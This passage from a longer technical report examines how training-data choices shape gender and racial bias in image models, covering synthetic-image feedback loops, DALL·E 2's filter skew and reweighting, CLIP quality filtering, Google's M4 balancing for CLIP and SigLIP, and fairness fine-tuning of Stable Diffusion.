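|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.1 | 5.0% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 11.0% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.7% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 12.1% |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 4.8% | 6.1 | 0.6 | 14.6% |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 4.5% | 5.3 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
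| 80% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.6% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 11.1% |
| All | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.1% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.2% |

ClipCap's skin-tone leakage increased most clearly, nearly tripling. Transformer's gender leakage doubled when 20% of the photographs were replaced with generated images, then fell below its starting level as more were replaced. The rise at 20% could matter more than the later fall, because a web scrape is more likely to be one-fifth generated than entirely generated, but a single jump like this may also be noise.

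### Why the loop didn't take hold

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the photographs were already so skewed that adding generated images couldn't make the dataset much worse. In the part of Conceptual Captions used for testing, 3,166 images show people with lighter skin and 318 show people with darker skin. If Stable Diffusion's images have similar proportions, replacing the photographs with them changes little.

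The second explanation is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws faces poorly, particularly when a picture contains several people. A model trained on these images can't learn gender associations from faces too blurred to show gender, which may be why some of the gender gaps narrowed. The researchers warn against relying on this, since newer generators may not have the flaw. The generator also added stereotypes of its own, tending to produce clichéd images when a caption contained a word like "turban" or "tribal", which could make ethnic stereotypes worse.

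The choice of prompts probably matters at least as much. The team used the original captions as prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues found very little amplification when they prompted Stable Diffusion with captions from its training data, so the new pictures were probably about as skewed as those they replaced. People who post generated pictures online often write short prompts like "a lawyer", and a test that used such prompts might have found more amplification.

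The experiment is also small, with less than a hundredth of the data that OpenAI used for CLIP, and it covers only one generation of models. Still, it shows that generated pictures don't inevitably make bias worse, so a developer who corrects only the data can't rely on removing every generated picture instead of checking the photographs. Chen and colleagues recommend filtering for bias whether or not a dataset contains generated pictures.

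### Ten rounds on a model's own pictures

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran the loop for longer. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate images for 1,000 COCO captions, fine-tuned it on those images, and repeated this ten times with the same captions. Before and after this process, they had the model generate 100 images of each of ten occupations.

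The share of women generally rose, even in occupations where women were already a large majority. If the loop had only strengthened stereotypes, the share of men would have risen in male-dominated occupations. The captions contained no gendered words, so they don't explain the shift either. The pictures had also become more colourful with each round, and the researchers wondered whether the model associated strong colours with women. When they toned down the colours after every round, most occupations moved back towards their original gender mix.

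In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, a text-only study, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained language models on generated text. They found that bias could grow before there were strong signs that quality was falling, so a developer who monitored only output quality could miss it.

Hu and colleagues used the same generator as Chen and colleagues, so their test doesn't show what happens when the faces are sharp. It does show a weakness in correcting only the data. A developer could keep the numbers of men and women equal in every batch of generated pictures and still miss a drift that starts with the colours. To find it, the developer would also have to test the new model's pictures.

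## DALL·E 2: a safety filter that removed more women than men

Removing pictures from a dataset can skew it, even when the reasons for removing them are unrelated to gender or race. In 2022 OpenAI reported an example from DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. The company had deleted sexual and violent pictures so that the model wouldn't learn to draw them. It then found that it had disproportionately removed pictures of women, so it gave some of the remaining pictures extra weight in training to compensate.

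### A filter that removed too much on purpose

OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent pictures, starting with a few hundred examples per category of what to remove and what to keep. It then had people label pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong, including some that a classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To find harmful pictures that a classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, noted which known harmful examples they tended to miss, and searched the dataset for similar pictures.

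OpenAI set the final classifiers to catch as much harmful material as possible, even though this caused many false alarms. It reasoned that fine-tuning a model later to add missing knowledge is easier than removing what the model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, DALL·E 2's predecessor, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

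The filters analyzed only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions as a separate check. It compared how often a few words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent, and "man" 6% less frequent.

This gap is real but not very large. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up 47.8% of the mentions afterwards. If women were 20% of the CEO pictures before filtering (an invented figure), the same two rates would reduce their share to 18.6%, which is far from "almost exclusively" men. The filters may have removed women CEOs at a much higher rate than other women, or a high guidance scale may have widened a small gap. The CEO example may also rest on few pictures, since OpenAI gives no count. The word count also misses every picture of a woman whose caption just says "CEO", and according to Seshadri and colleagues,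 those captions have the most influence on what a model draws for that word.

### Two suspected causes

OpenAI suspected two causes. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more of them. The classifiers may also be biased, flagging a harmless picture of a woman but passing a similar picture of a man. OpenAI had tried to prevent this bias when it collected and checked its data.

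Other datasets offer some evidence for the first cause. Birhane and colleagues had already found sexual terms alongside words like "Latina" and "nun" in LAION-400M. *Large image datasets* (2020) reports that, among ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs, software that detects sexual content gave the highest scores to those that showed mostly young women. But that software may score women too high, so the test can't separate the two causes.

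*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) offers a cleaner test of the second cause because it uses pictures that no filter should remove. The study ran three classifiers on nudes from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, and counted every picture flagged as unsafe as a mistake. Two of the three wrongly flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men. The study tested different classifiers from OpenAI's, and used paintings rather than photographs, but its result makes OpenAI's suspicion plausible.

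A more accurate classifier would fix the second problem but not the first. Most of the pictures OpenAI deleted were harmless, so false alarms could easily have created the gap.

### Reweighting the pictures that were left

OpenAI gave the remaining pictures more weight in training if they were of a kind that the filters had thinned out. It didn't restore any deleted pictures.

The company explains the idea with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so a model trained on them will draw too many cats. Doubling the training penalty for every dog picture restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including each one twice.

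For real data, OpenAI wanted a method that didn't require anyone to choose the categories by hand:

1. Draw pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets in equal numbers.
2. Train a new classifier to guess which dataset each picture came from.
3. Use its guess to give every picture x in the filtered dataset a weight, w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).
4. Multiply the training penalty for each picture by its weight.

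If the classifier puts the chance that a picture came from the unfiltered dataset at 0.8, the picture's weight w(x) is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the two samples are the same size, by Bayes' rule w(x) equals the picture's frequency in the unfiltered data divided by its frequency in the filtered data. Multiplying the filtered frequency by w(x) therefore gives the unfiltered frequency.

Here is the formula applied to 500 cats and 500 dogs, with a classifier that can tell only which animal a picture shows:

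| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| After filtering | 250 (67%) | 125 (33%) |
| P(unfiltered) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Weighted count | 187.5 (50%) | 187.5 (50%) |

A dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A very good one would learn the filters' own rule and recognise every deleted picture. But the surviving pictures are all in both datasets, so it would give them the same weight (0.95, if the filters removed 5%), and the dogs would stay outnumbered. OpenAI therefore used a single simple layer on top of a small CLIP model, which could pick up broad categories without learning exactly which pictures the filters would delete.

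Even when reweighting works as planned, it can't restore a kind of picture that the filters removed completely. If they deleted every picture of a woman in a swimsuit, reweighting could only give more weight to pictures of women in other clothes. Large weights may also make a model more likely to copy its training pictures, since giving a picture more weight is like repeating it in the dataset. In the same project, OpenAI found that when its models reproduced a training picture almost exactly, the dataset always contained many near-duplicates of it.

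### The result, and the skew it left alone

OpenAI fine-tuned its filtered model with the new weights, then repeated the word count, with each caption counting as much as its picture's weight.

| Word | Change after filtering | Change after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| "Woman" | −14% | −1% |
| "Man" | −6% | +1% |

After weighting, the words "man" and "woman" were each within about one percentage point of their original frequency. (OpenAI's sentence about the result names "man" first but gives the earlier figures as 14% and 6%, so the 14% must refer to "woman". The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* lists "woman" first.) Most of the other words that OpenAI checked also improved. This is encouraging because the weights came from the pictures alone, yet the captions moved back too. These counts describe the weighted data, not the model's output. For the output, OpenAI reports only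 that the fine-tuned model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias.

The unfiltered model is the right comparison because OpenAI was only trying to match it. If 20% of the CEOs in the original data were women, perfect reweighting would bring the share back to 20%. The company wrote that fixing biases in the original dataset was "beyond the scope" of the work. A developer could instead use weights to reach a chosen target, such as an even split, as Google later did with training data for CLIP, but would then have to defend that target. OpenAI didn't have to decide how many CEOs should be women, but its approach preserved the skew in the web data.

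Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) illustrated DALL·E 2's gender and racial bias with pictures of lawyers and flight attendants from OpenAI's own documentation. OpenAI later addressed some of this bias at the output stage, with a technique it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For its next generator, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. It loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more pictures to train on. OpenAI says it also reduced the model's bias against drawing women, because women had made up a disproportionate share of the pictures the sexual filter removed. The card repeats the two suspected causes but gives no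 figures, so we can't tell how much the change helped.

A looser filter leaves more unwanted content for later stages to catch. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew suggestive pictures for innocent prompts, such as one about a person enjoying a picnic, and the problem was most noticeable with women. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to the filters. It added a check on finished pictures. If the check detects a suggestive one, the system runs the prompt again and steers the model away from such content. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7%.

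By default, DALL·E 3 drew people who were disproportionately white, young and female. The card describes DALL·E 2's biases as similar, so the surplus of women is not clear evidence that OpenAI had overcorrected. A model can also draw too many women overall but too few in particular jobs. *The Digital Mirror* found that DALL·E 3 drew hardly any women in some gender-balanced jobs. So a developer who checks a filter by counting all the women it removes could miss the change that matters most for a prompt like "a ceo".

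OpenAI still filters its training data. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions safety classifiers that keep out harmful or sensitive content, but gives no figures on which groups' pictures they remove most.

### Quality filters change who is in the data too

Filters usually remove pictures from a web scrape because the caption seems not to match or the picture looks poor, rather than because the picture is sexual or violent. Hong and colleagues' audit, cited in the first section, measured how the usual CLIP filter changes a sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool when it keeps the best-matching 30%.

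Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-recognition software on 100,000 of the pictures and looked at the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, which raised the male share from 58.7% to 62.1%. A man's picture was about 15% more likely to survive than a woman's, compared with about 9% for OpenAI's safety filters, judging by the two caption words OpenAI counted. The measures differ (faces in one case, captions in the other), but a filter unrelated to sexual content seems to have had at least as large an effect.

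Which gender passed the filter more often depended on age. Among the youngest people, girls outnumbered boys and passed more often, while above age 20 men outnumbered women and passed more often. Hong and colleagues call this extra loss for scarce groups *exclusion amplification*. Language followed the same pattern. English captions made up 35.5% of the raw sample and 48% of them passed, which implies that they made up about 57% of the filtered data, as one would expect from a filter that learned from English captions.

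Race followed the pattern less closely. Faces labelled White were by far the most common, at 66.8%, but faces labelled Black or Latino passed the filter more often. Faces labelled Asian passed least often. The race labels came from CLIP's vectors, so they show how CLIP sorts faces.

The filter also changed which words went with which gender. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also had a word for a man, while captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they had a word for a woman. Restoring the overall number of women would not undo this shift in association bias. Hong and colleagues don't claim that CLIP's stereotypes caused all of these differences. Some websites have better alt text than others, and pictures of one group may come from those sites more often.

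A different filter favours women. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines the software that LAION used to rate how attractive pictures are, which helped select training data for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. About 625,000 of some 1.2 billion pictures got into the highest-rated set. Pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than average to be included, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. In that set, 15,706 captions had the word "woman" or "women", 102 had "gay" and none had "non-binary". A developer who uses both a safety filter and an attractiveness filter could end up with about as many women as before, but in quite different pictures.

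Developers now filter far more heavily than OpenAI did in 2022. *WeLM-Image* (2026) kept about 0.6 billion of 5 billion pictures after removing blurry, small, duplicate and unsafe ones. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, kept 46.3 million of LAION's 2.1 billion English pairs, using attractiveness scores as an early filter. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering, which include using two models related to CLIP to remove mismatched captions.

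OpenAI's reweighting would be harder to apply to a quality filter. It pushes the data back towards the unfiltered mix in every respect that its classifier can detect. That makes sense when a filter has a narrow purpose and its other effects are accidental. A quality filter is supposed to change the mix, so a developer would have to decide which changes to undo (fewer older women, say) and which to keep (fewer blurry pictures).

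## Google's balanced datasets: what 150 CLIP models showed

OpenAI used weights to bring its filtered data back to the mix it had scraped from the web. Weights can also move a dataset to a mix that the developer chooses, such as one where women make up half of the people in every job. To test what this does to a model, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models on original or balanced web data and measured the stereotypes in each. The audit of LAION-400M compared existing models with web data, while this experiment shows how changing the data affects a model.

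### Labelling the picture and the caption separately

The team's method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), starts by labelling every image-text pair for perceived gender and occupation. An image classifier labels the picture, and a word search labels the caption.

The word search and the image classifier each catch things that the other misses. For a picture captioned "female judge sentencing", the word search found a gender and a job that the classifier missed. For one captioned "archery bow and arrow aim", the word search found nothing, but the classifier detected a woman and a sport.

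M4 keeps image labels and caption labels separate because merging them can hide an association between gender and occupation. The paper gives an invented example of eight image-caption pairs, four for each gender. If the labels are merged, so that an occupation counts if it appears in either the image or the caption, half of each group has the occupation and the data look balanced. But the image classifier finds the occupation in two images from one group and none from the other, so CLIP's image encoder could still learn to associate the occupation with one gender. M4 is therefore designed to remove the association between every gender label and every occupation label, whether they come from images or captions.

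### The two constraints

M4 then gives every pair a weight, q, which is its chance of staying in the dataset. Let s be 1 if the pair shows a member of a given group and 0 if it doesn't, let π be the group's target share, and let y be 1 if the pair has a given occupation label. The weights have to satisfy two constraints:

|E[q · (s − π)]| ≤ ε_R,

|E[q · (s − π) · y]| ≤ ε_D,

where E is the average over all pairs and the two ε are small tolerances. Under the first constraint, the group makes up its target share of the weighted data. Under the second, it makes up that same share of the pairs with the occupation. If the target for women is one half, women have to be half of all the people pictured, half of the pilots and half of the nurses. The first constraint limits representation bias, and the second limits association bias.

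When the group is exactly at its target, the average in the second constraint, divided by the average weight, equals the covariance between group and occupation. If the average is zero, the covariance is too. Quantities with zero covariance can still be related, but not when each can only be 0 or 1, as these labels are. Someone's gender label then gives no information about their occupation label.

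Most web pictures don't show people, so in one demonstration the team aimed for 12% of all image-text pairs to show men and 12% to show women.

### What balancing costs in a small example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of one person each, and the target is half men and half women.

| | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
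| Other jobs | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |

Before balancing, 16.7% of the men (90 of 540) and 2.2% of the women (10 of 460) are pilots, an association bias of 14.5 percentage points. The photographs of other jobs are already split evenly between men and women, so they can keep a weight of 1, and so can the ten women pilots. Giving the male pilots a weight of 1/9 makes the sum in the second constraint 90 × 1/9 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 0, and the sum in the first is also zero.

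This means keeping 10 of the 90 male pilots, which removes the link between gender and flying. The dataset loses 80 photographs, or 8% of the total, but these are 80% of its pilots. A model trained on the rest would have far fewer examples of cockpits and uniforms and might get worse at recognising them.

Weights above 1 would avoid this loss. If each photograph of a male pilot counted as 5/9 and each photograph of a female pilot as 5, the two groups would have equal weight and the total weight for pilots would stay the same. But ten photographs would then carry half of that weight, and a model might memorise them. M4 allows weights above 1, but the team dropped pairs instead because earlier studies had found that this tends to work better.

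Finding the best set of pairs to keep is too hard to compute exactly at full scale, so M4 gives each pair a probability of being kept. It favors probabilities close to a common rate and penalizes every constraint that the data still violate. It adjusts its settings after each example, so it never has to compare all the pairs at once. The team set the common rate at 90%, the highest at which the data could still meet the constraints.

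Balancing removed a tenth of the pairs, mainly pictures of people. An object detector applied the label "adult" about 25% less often afterward.

### Three datasets in different orders

The team used English pairs from WebLI, Google's private collection of web images and captions, and compared three versions of the data. The first was the original, and the second was balanced for gender and occupation. The third was also balanced for 42 *proxies*, things that might link gender and occupation indirectly, such as briefcases, helmets and sewing.

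To see when balanced data matters most, the researchers trained some models on it from start to finish, some for only the first or last 10% or 90% of training, and some not at all. Each model trained on a billion pairs, which took about 1.3 days on 64 of Google's chips. They also varied the size of the encoders and the length of their vectors, and ran every setting three times from different random starting points.

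### The last data seen decides one kind of bias

To measure representation bias, the team showed each model 8,000 random ImageNet pictures and had it choose between "man" and "woman" for each one. Few ImageNet pictures show people, and a picture of a car gives no reason to prefer either word, so the choices should split evenly on average. Balancing the data brought the split closer to even, but training for longer on the original data didn't help.

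The most recent data had by far the largest influence on representation bias. A model trained on the original data for the first 90% of training and on balanced data for the last 10% had a representation bias close to that of a model trained only on balanced data. Similarly, a model that started with balanced data could lose most of the benefit in a short final stretch on ordinary data. A developer can therefore correct this bias in a finished CLIP model with a little more training, but whoever trains the model next can undo the correction just as easily.

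To measure association bias, the team used photographs of men and women from three datasets: FairFace and UTKFace, which contain faces, and MIAP, which contains more everyday scenes. They measured how much more strongly the model matched each photograph to an occupation's name than to an empty caption, and compared the results for men and women. They then averaged the size of this gap between men and women over all the occupations.

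Balancing reduced this bias too. The gap shrank gradually with more time spent on balanced data, and it made little difference whether that data came first or last. Longer training on the original data widened the gap, probably because the model had more time to learn the associations.

The paper doesn't explain why the two biases behave so differently. One possible reason is that representation bias is a single tendency to favour "man" over "woman", which a model can change with a small adjustment, and every batch pushes it in that direction. Association bias consists of many separate links, such as those between gender and particular occupations, and a model may need to train on many examples of pilots, judges and nurses to unlearn them all.

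Because of this difference, a developer who fine-tunes a CLIP model on balanced data for the last tenth of its training may stop it from associating cars with men but leave most of its link between pilots and men. Anyone who tests the model only on pictures without people would conclude that the correction had worked.

### Why proxies help one bias and hurt the other

A model can still learn to associate pilots with men from a dataset with equal numbers of male and female pilots. Cockpits are full of machinery, and if other pictures of machinery in the data mostly show men, the model can link pilots to men through the machinery. This is why the team balanced the 42 proxies, which they got by prompting a language model for objects that might link gender with occupations, such as benches for judges and briefcases for managers.

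Balancing the proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with longer vectors and more training. That makes sense because the test for this bias uses pictures of objects. If cars and tools appear equally often with men and women in the training data, the model should be less likely to label them male.

But adding the proxies led to more association bias than balancing gender and occupation alone. The team's explanation is that M4 trades constraints against each other when the data can't meet them all, and adding 42 objects makes the occupation constraints harder to meet.

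An incomplete list can itself do harm, according to the paper's appendix. For example, headsets might appear mostly with women, because of pictures of call centres, and machinery mostly with men. Cockpits contain both, so the two associations partly cancel out. If a developer balances the headsets but overlooks the machinery, only the association with men remains.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, created this problem on purpose with pictures of handwritten digits. A model had to decide whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and each picture had red or blue noise at the top. In the training data, the colour nearly gave away the answer. The researchers then tested the model on pictures where the colour meant nothing and looked at the group with the lowest accuracy:

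| Training data | Accuracy for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Colour linked to the answer | 38.0% |
| Balanced for colour | 83.6% |
| Balanced for colour, but with a second cue left in | 55.5% |

The second cue, a green cross in the top left or top right corner, was linked to both the colour and the answer. Balancing worked well when the researchers had balanced the only misleading cue, but much less well when there was another they hadn't balanced.

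Nobody can list all the cues in web data. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* describes a test with pictures of construction workers and nurses whose gender was unclear. Changing only the colour of a hat or a set of scrubs shifted the models' internal gender associations, probably because pink often appears with women in the training data. The list of 42 proxies includes scrubs and helmets but no colours.

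### Better at objects, worse at captions

Balancing also made the CLIP models better, on average, at classifying pictures and worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. Both effects were statistically significant.

Balancing helped classification and hurt retrieval because it left fewer pictures of people in the training data. Most pictures in classification tests like ImageNet show objects and animals, so a model does better on them when it trains on more of those and fewer people. In COCO, a standard retrieval test, about 40% of the pictures have captions that mention people, and a model trained on fewer people does worse on them.

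The researchers confirmed this by randomly removing pairs with people, regardless of gender. The more they removed, the better the models classified and the worse they retrieved, just as with M4. So retrieval got worse because the data had fewer people, not because the remaining ones were balanced.

That suggests another way to balance the data. In a further test, the team kept the pairs but replaced words such as "female" and "gentlemen" in the captions with "person" and "people". This largely avoided the effect on quality, and the team left the method for later work. It might suit image generators too, since they seem to learn most about a job from captions that don't mention gender. But if a developer rewrote every caption this way, the model would never learn what "woman" means, and users could no longer use it to search for pictures of women.

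M4 itself didn't have this side effect. The team tested how well the balanced models could tell men from women and found no significant difference from the models trained on the original data.

### A larger run with SigLIP

The team then tried M4 with SigLIP, which, unlike CLIP, classifies each combination of picture and caption separately as a match or a mismatch. They removed pairs whose picture and caption fitted poorly, and trained two models on 10 billion pairs each, one with balancing (including the proxies) and one without.

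SigLIP's scores aren't calibrated as probabilities, so the researchers instead measured association bias by drawing one random picture of a man and one of a woman and having the model pick which showed, say, a nurse. The gap for an occupation is the difference between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman. The table gives the largest gap among all the occupations, in percentage points.

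| Photographs | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

On FairFace, a gap of 38.8 means that the original model picked the same gender about 69% of the time for its most skewed occupation. After balancing, this fell to about 65%. The improvement is modest, given that the balanced model trained only on data with the measured link between gender and occupation largely removed. Other occupations have smaller gaps, and the most skewed occupation may differ before and after balancing.

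The audit of LAION-400M left open whether the counts of men and women shape a model's associations directly or partly stand in for other cues. In Google's study, balancing the counts removed roughly a quarter or less of the largest gap, so other cues probably matter a good deal. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different data and measures.

The SigLIP run included the proxies, which had made association bias worse in the earlier experiments, so balancing gender and occupation alone might have narrowed the gaps further.

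This time balancing didn't reduce quality:

| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, without examples | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, with ten examples per category | 70.7% | 71.4% |
| COCO, right caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, right picture among the top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

Two more retrieval scores, on the Flickr dataset, rose slightly. Gains this small could be due to chance, since the comparison uses only one model of each kind. But all six scores rose, so a serious loss of quality is unlikely.

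Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit the quality filter and the better model design. They may be right, but the SigLIP models also trained on ten times as many image-text pairs as the CLIP models, and removing some images of people can do less harm when there are ten times as many. To separate the three explanations, someone would have to test each change on its own.

The filter may also have a drawback. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared web data filtered by CLIP with an unfiltered English sample of the same size. The filtered data gave better results on standard tests such as ImageNet but worse results on tests of cultural diversity and fairness. Ghate and colleagues also found stronger biases in models trained on heavily filtered data.

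### A hundred billion pairs without balancing

Wang and colleagues' main experiment tested how these biases change when a developer adds more data instead of balancing it. It also isolated the effect of dataset size, which a comparison of the two LAION datasets couldn't do. The researchers collected 100 billion pairs from the web, removed harmful pictures and personal information but applied no quality filter, and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each of the three datasets. Every model saw 100 billion examples, so those trained on the smallest dataset went through it 100 times.

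The table shows how often each model preferred the label "male" over "female" for a random ImageNet picture.

| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (B) | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Medium (L) | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Large (H) | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

A hundred times as much data made no consistent difference. Wang and colleagues also had the largest model choose between two occupations, such as "nurse" or "doctor" and "secretary" or "manager", for photographs of men and women. Its associations between gender and occupation were no weaker after training on 100 billion image-text pairs than after training on 10 billion. More data did help it recognise places and objects from cultures that are rare on the web.

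### Balanced data in a released model

Google has since applied M4's filters to the WebLI data for a new family of models that anyone can download, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). The table compares representation bias in these models and the previous generation. Representation bias is the distance, in percentage points, from an even split on random pictures, so 35.5 means that a model chooses "man" 85.5% of the time.

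| Model | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B/16 (86 million parameters) | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| L/16 (303 million) | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| So400m/14 (400 million) | 33.3 | 7.4 |

These reductions are large, and balancing probably caused most of them, since more data alone had not reduced this bias. But the comparison isn't a controlled test, because SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and to predict hidden parts of pictures, and about a tenth of its data came from non-English web pages.

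Tschannen and colleagues note that the larger SigLIP 2 models are less biased, but size made hardly any difference among the first SigLIP models. The small SigLIP 2 models may also have improved less because their training ended with an extra round on 4 billion examples that a larger model had helped to select. The paper doesn't test whether this selection brought back some of the skew. If it did, the effect on representation bias would have been outsized, because that bias depends mostly on the last data a model is trained on.

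A more important gap is that the paper reports no figure for association bias, which the filters were also meant to reduce. Representation bias is the easier of the two to correct, so its drop from 35.5 to 7.3 doesn't show that SigLIP 2 no longer associates nurses with women. Differences in accuracy between pictures from richer and poorer households barely changed, which is less surprising because the filters didn't balance for income.

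### "From the outset", but not alone

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start of training. Their results support this because association bias depends on the total time spent on balanced data, while representation bias depends on the data the model sees last. A model that trains on balanced data throughout therefore does well on both, even though early training matters no more than later training. A company that has already trained a model would have to train again to follow this advice, which is expensive.

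They also conclude that balancing isn't enough and that developers should combine it with corrections during training and at output. The gaps that remained in SigLIP support this, as does a smaller comparison in the paper's appendix. There the researchers trained a simple classifier on personal records to predict whether someone had a high income, and compared M4 with other corrections. The gap in this comparison is the difference between how often the classifier predicted a high income for men and for women.

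| Correction | Where it acts | Gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 18.6 points | 14.5% |
| M4 | Data | 9.1 points | 15.6% |
| Reduction method | Training | 1.0 points | 16.4% |
| Threshold optimiser | Output | 0.9 points | 19.9% |
| Randomised threshold optimiser | Output | 0.8 points | 16.9% |

M4 halved the gap, while the corrections in training and at output almost removed it but caused more errors. On a second task, predicting who would default on a credit card, the gap was only 2.1 points before correction, and no kind of correction was clearly better than the others. These tasks are also much simpler than CLIP's. The income classifier makes one kind of decision, so a developer can adjust its cut-off until the results are equal. That isn't possible with CLIP, because it can match a picture with any text and a developer can't adjust a cut-off for every possible sentence.

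Combining corrections can also make results worse. In the experiment with the green cross, Schrouff and colleagues added a training penalty that discouraged the model from using the colour of the noise. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell to the level of guessing, and the researchers suspect the model had come to rely entirely on the cross. In another version of the task, the same penalty helped a great deal. In a test on product reviews, a similar penalty worked better on the original data than on the balanced data, because balancing had created a new statistical link that the penalty then acted against.

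The researchers also balanced the celebrity photographs in CelebA so that blond hair was no longer linked to gender. Training on the balanced photographs raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the model's overall accuracy of 83.9%. They conclude that developers shouldn't balance data by default and should first work out how the cues are connected. That advice is sensible for blond hair, but much harder to follow for billions of web pictures, where a developer would have to guess at most of the connections.

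### What the experiments leave out

The main experiments treat perceived gender as either male or female. M4 can handle many overlapping groups, and the team balanced age alongside gender in one demonstration, but the experiments with the 150 models didn't test whether balancing works for race. Balancing race would probably be harder. Some groups are so rare in web data that matching them across every occupation would mean dropping most pictures of everyone else, and labels for race are much less reliable than labels for gender. Balancing gender also depends on accurate labels. If the image classifier labels women in hard hats as men, the balanced dataset will contain more women engineers than the developer intended.

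The developer also has to decide which associations to remove. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose occupations and left open which associations are acceptable. Few people would want to remove the association between women and "bride", but people agree less about "nurse", where the skew in the pictures partly reflects who does the job.

All of these models match pictures with text rather than generate pictures. M4 may also suit a generator, because it reduces association bias in the data, which a high guidance scale can exaggerate. It should also help with captions that name a job but not a gender, because it balances picture labels and caption labels separately. If half of the pictured engineers are women, and captions name the gender of equal numbers of women and men, then the engineers whose captions don't mention gender must also be evenly split. But this depends on accurate labels, and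 nobody in these studies trained a generator on such data.

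## Correcting a finished model, and whether the correction is inherited

A company that already has a trained image model can correct it for far less than the cost of retraining it on balanced data. It can fine-tune the model until its pictures show a chosen mix of people, or find the parts of the model that respond to gender or race and weaken their effect. Both approaches reduce stereotypes but usually lower quality somewhat. Since many developers build on the same few models, correcting one of them could in theory benefit everyone who uses it, but the evidence for that is weak.

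### Fine-tuning towards a chosen mix

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that its pictures of people in each job would match a target, such as half men and half women. They didn't need a balanced set of photographs, because the model learns from pictures that it generates during fine-tuning. For gender, one round goes like this:

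1. The model draws 24 pictures for a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a plumber, a person".
2. A classifier estimates how likely it is that the largest face in each picture is a woman's.
3. For an even split, the software in effect tosses a coin 24 times to get a set of labels, then assigns them so that the pictures have to change as little as possible. Averaging over all possible tosses gives each picture a probability of being assigned "woman".
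4. If a picture has at least an 80% chance of being assigned one gender, that gender becomes its goal. The other pictures have no goal.
5. Training changes the weights so that the classifier's answers move towards the goals.

The penalty is

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ 0.8] · (−log hᵢ(yᵢ)),

where N is the number of pictures, yᵢ is the goal for picture i, cᵢ is the probability behind that goal, and hᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives it. The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

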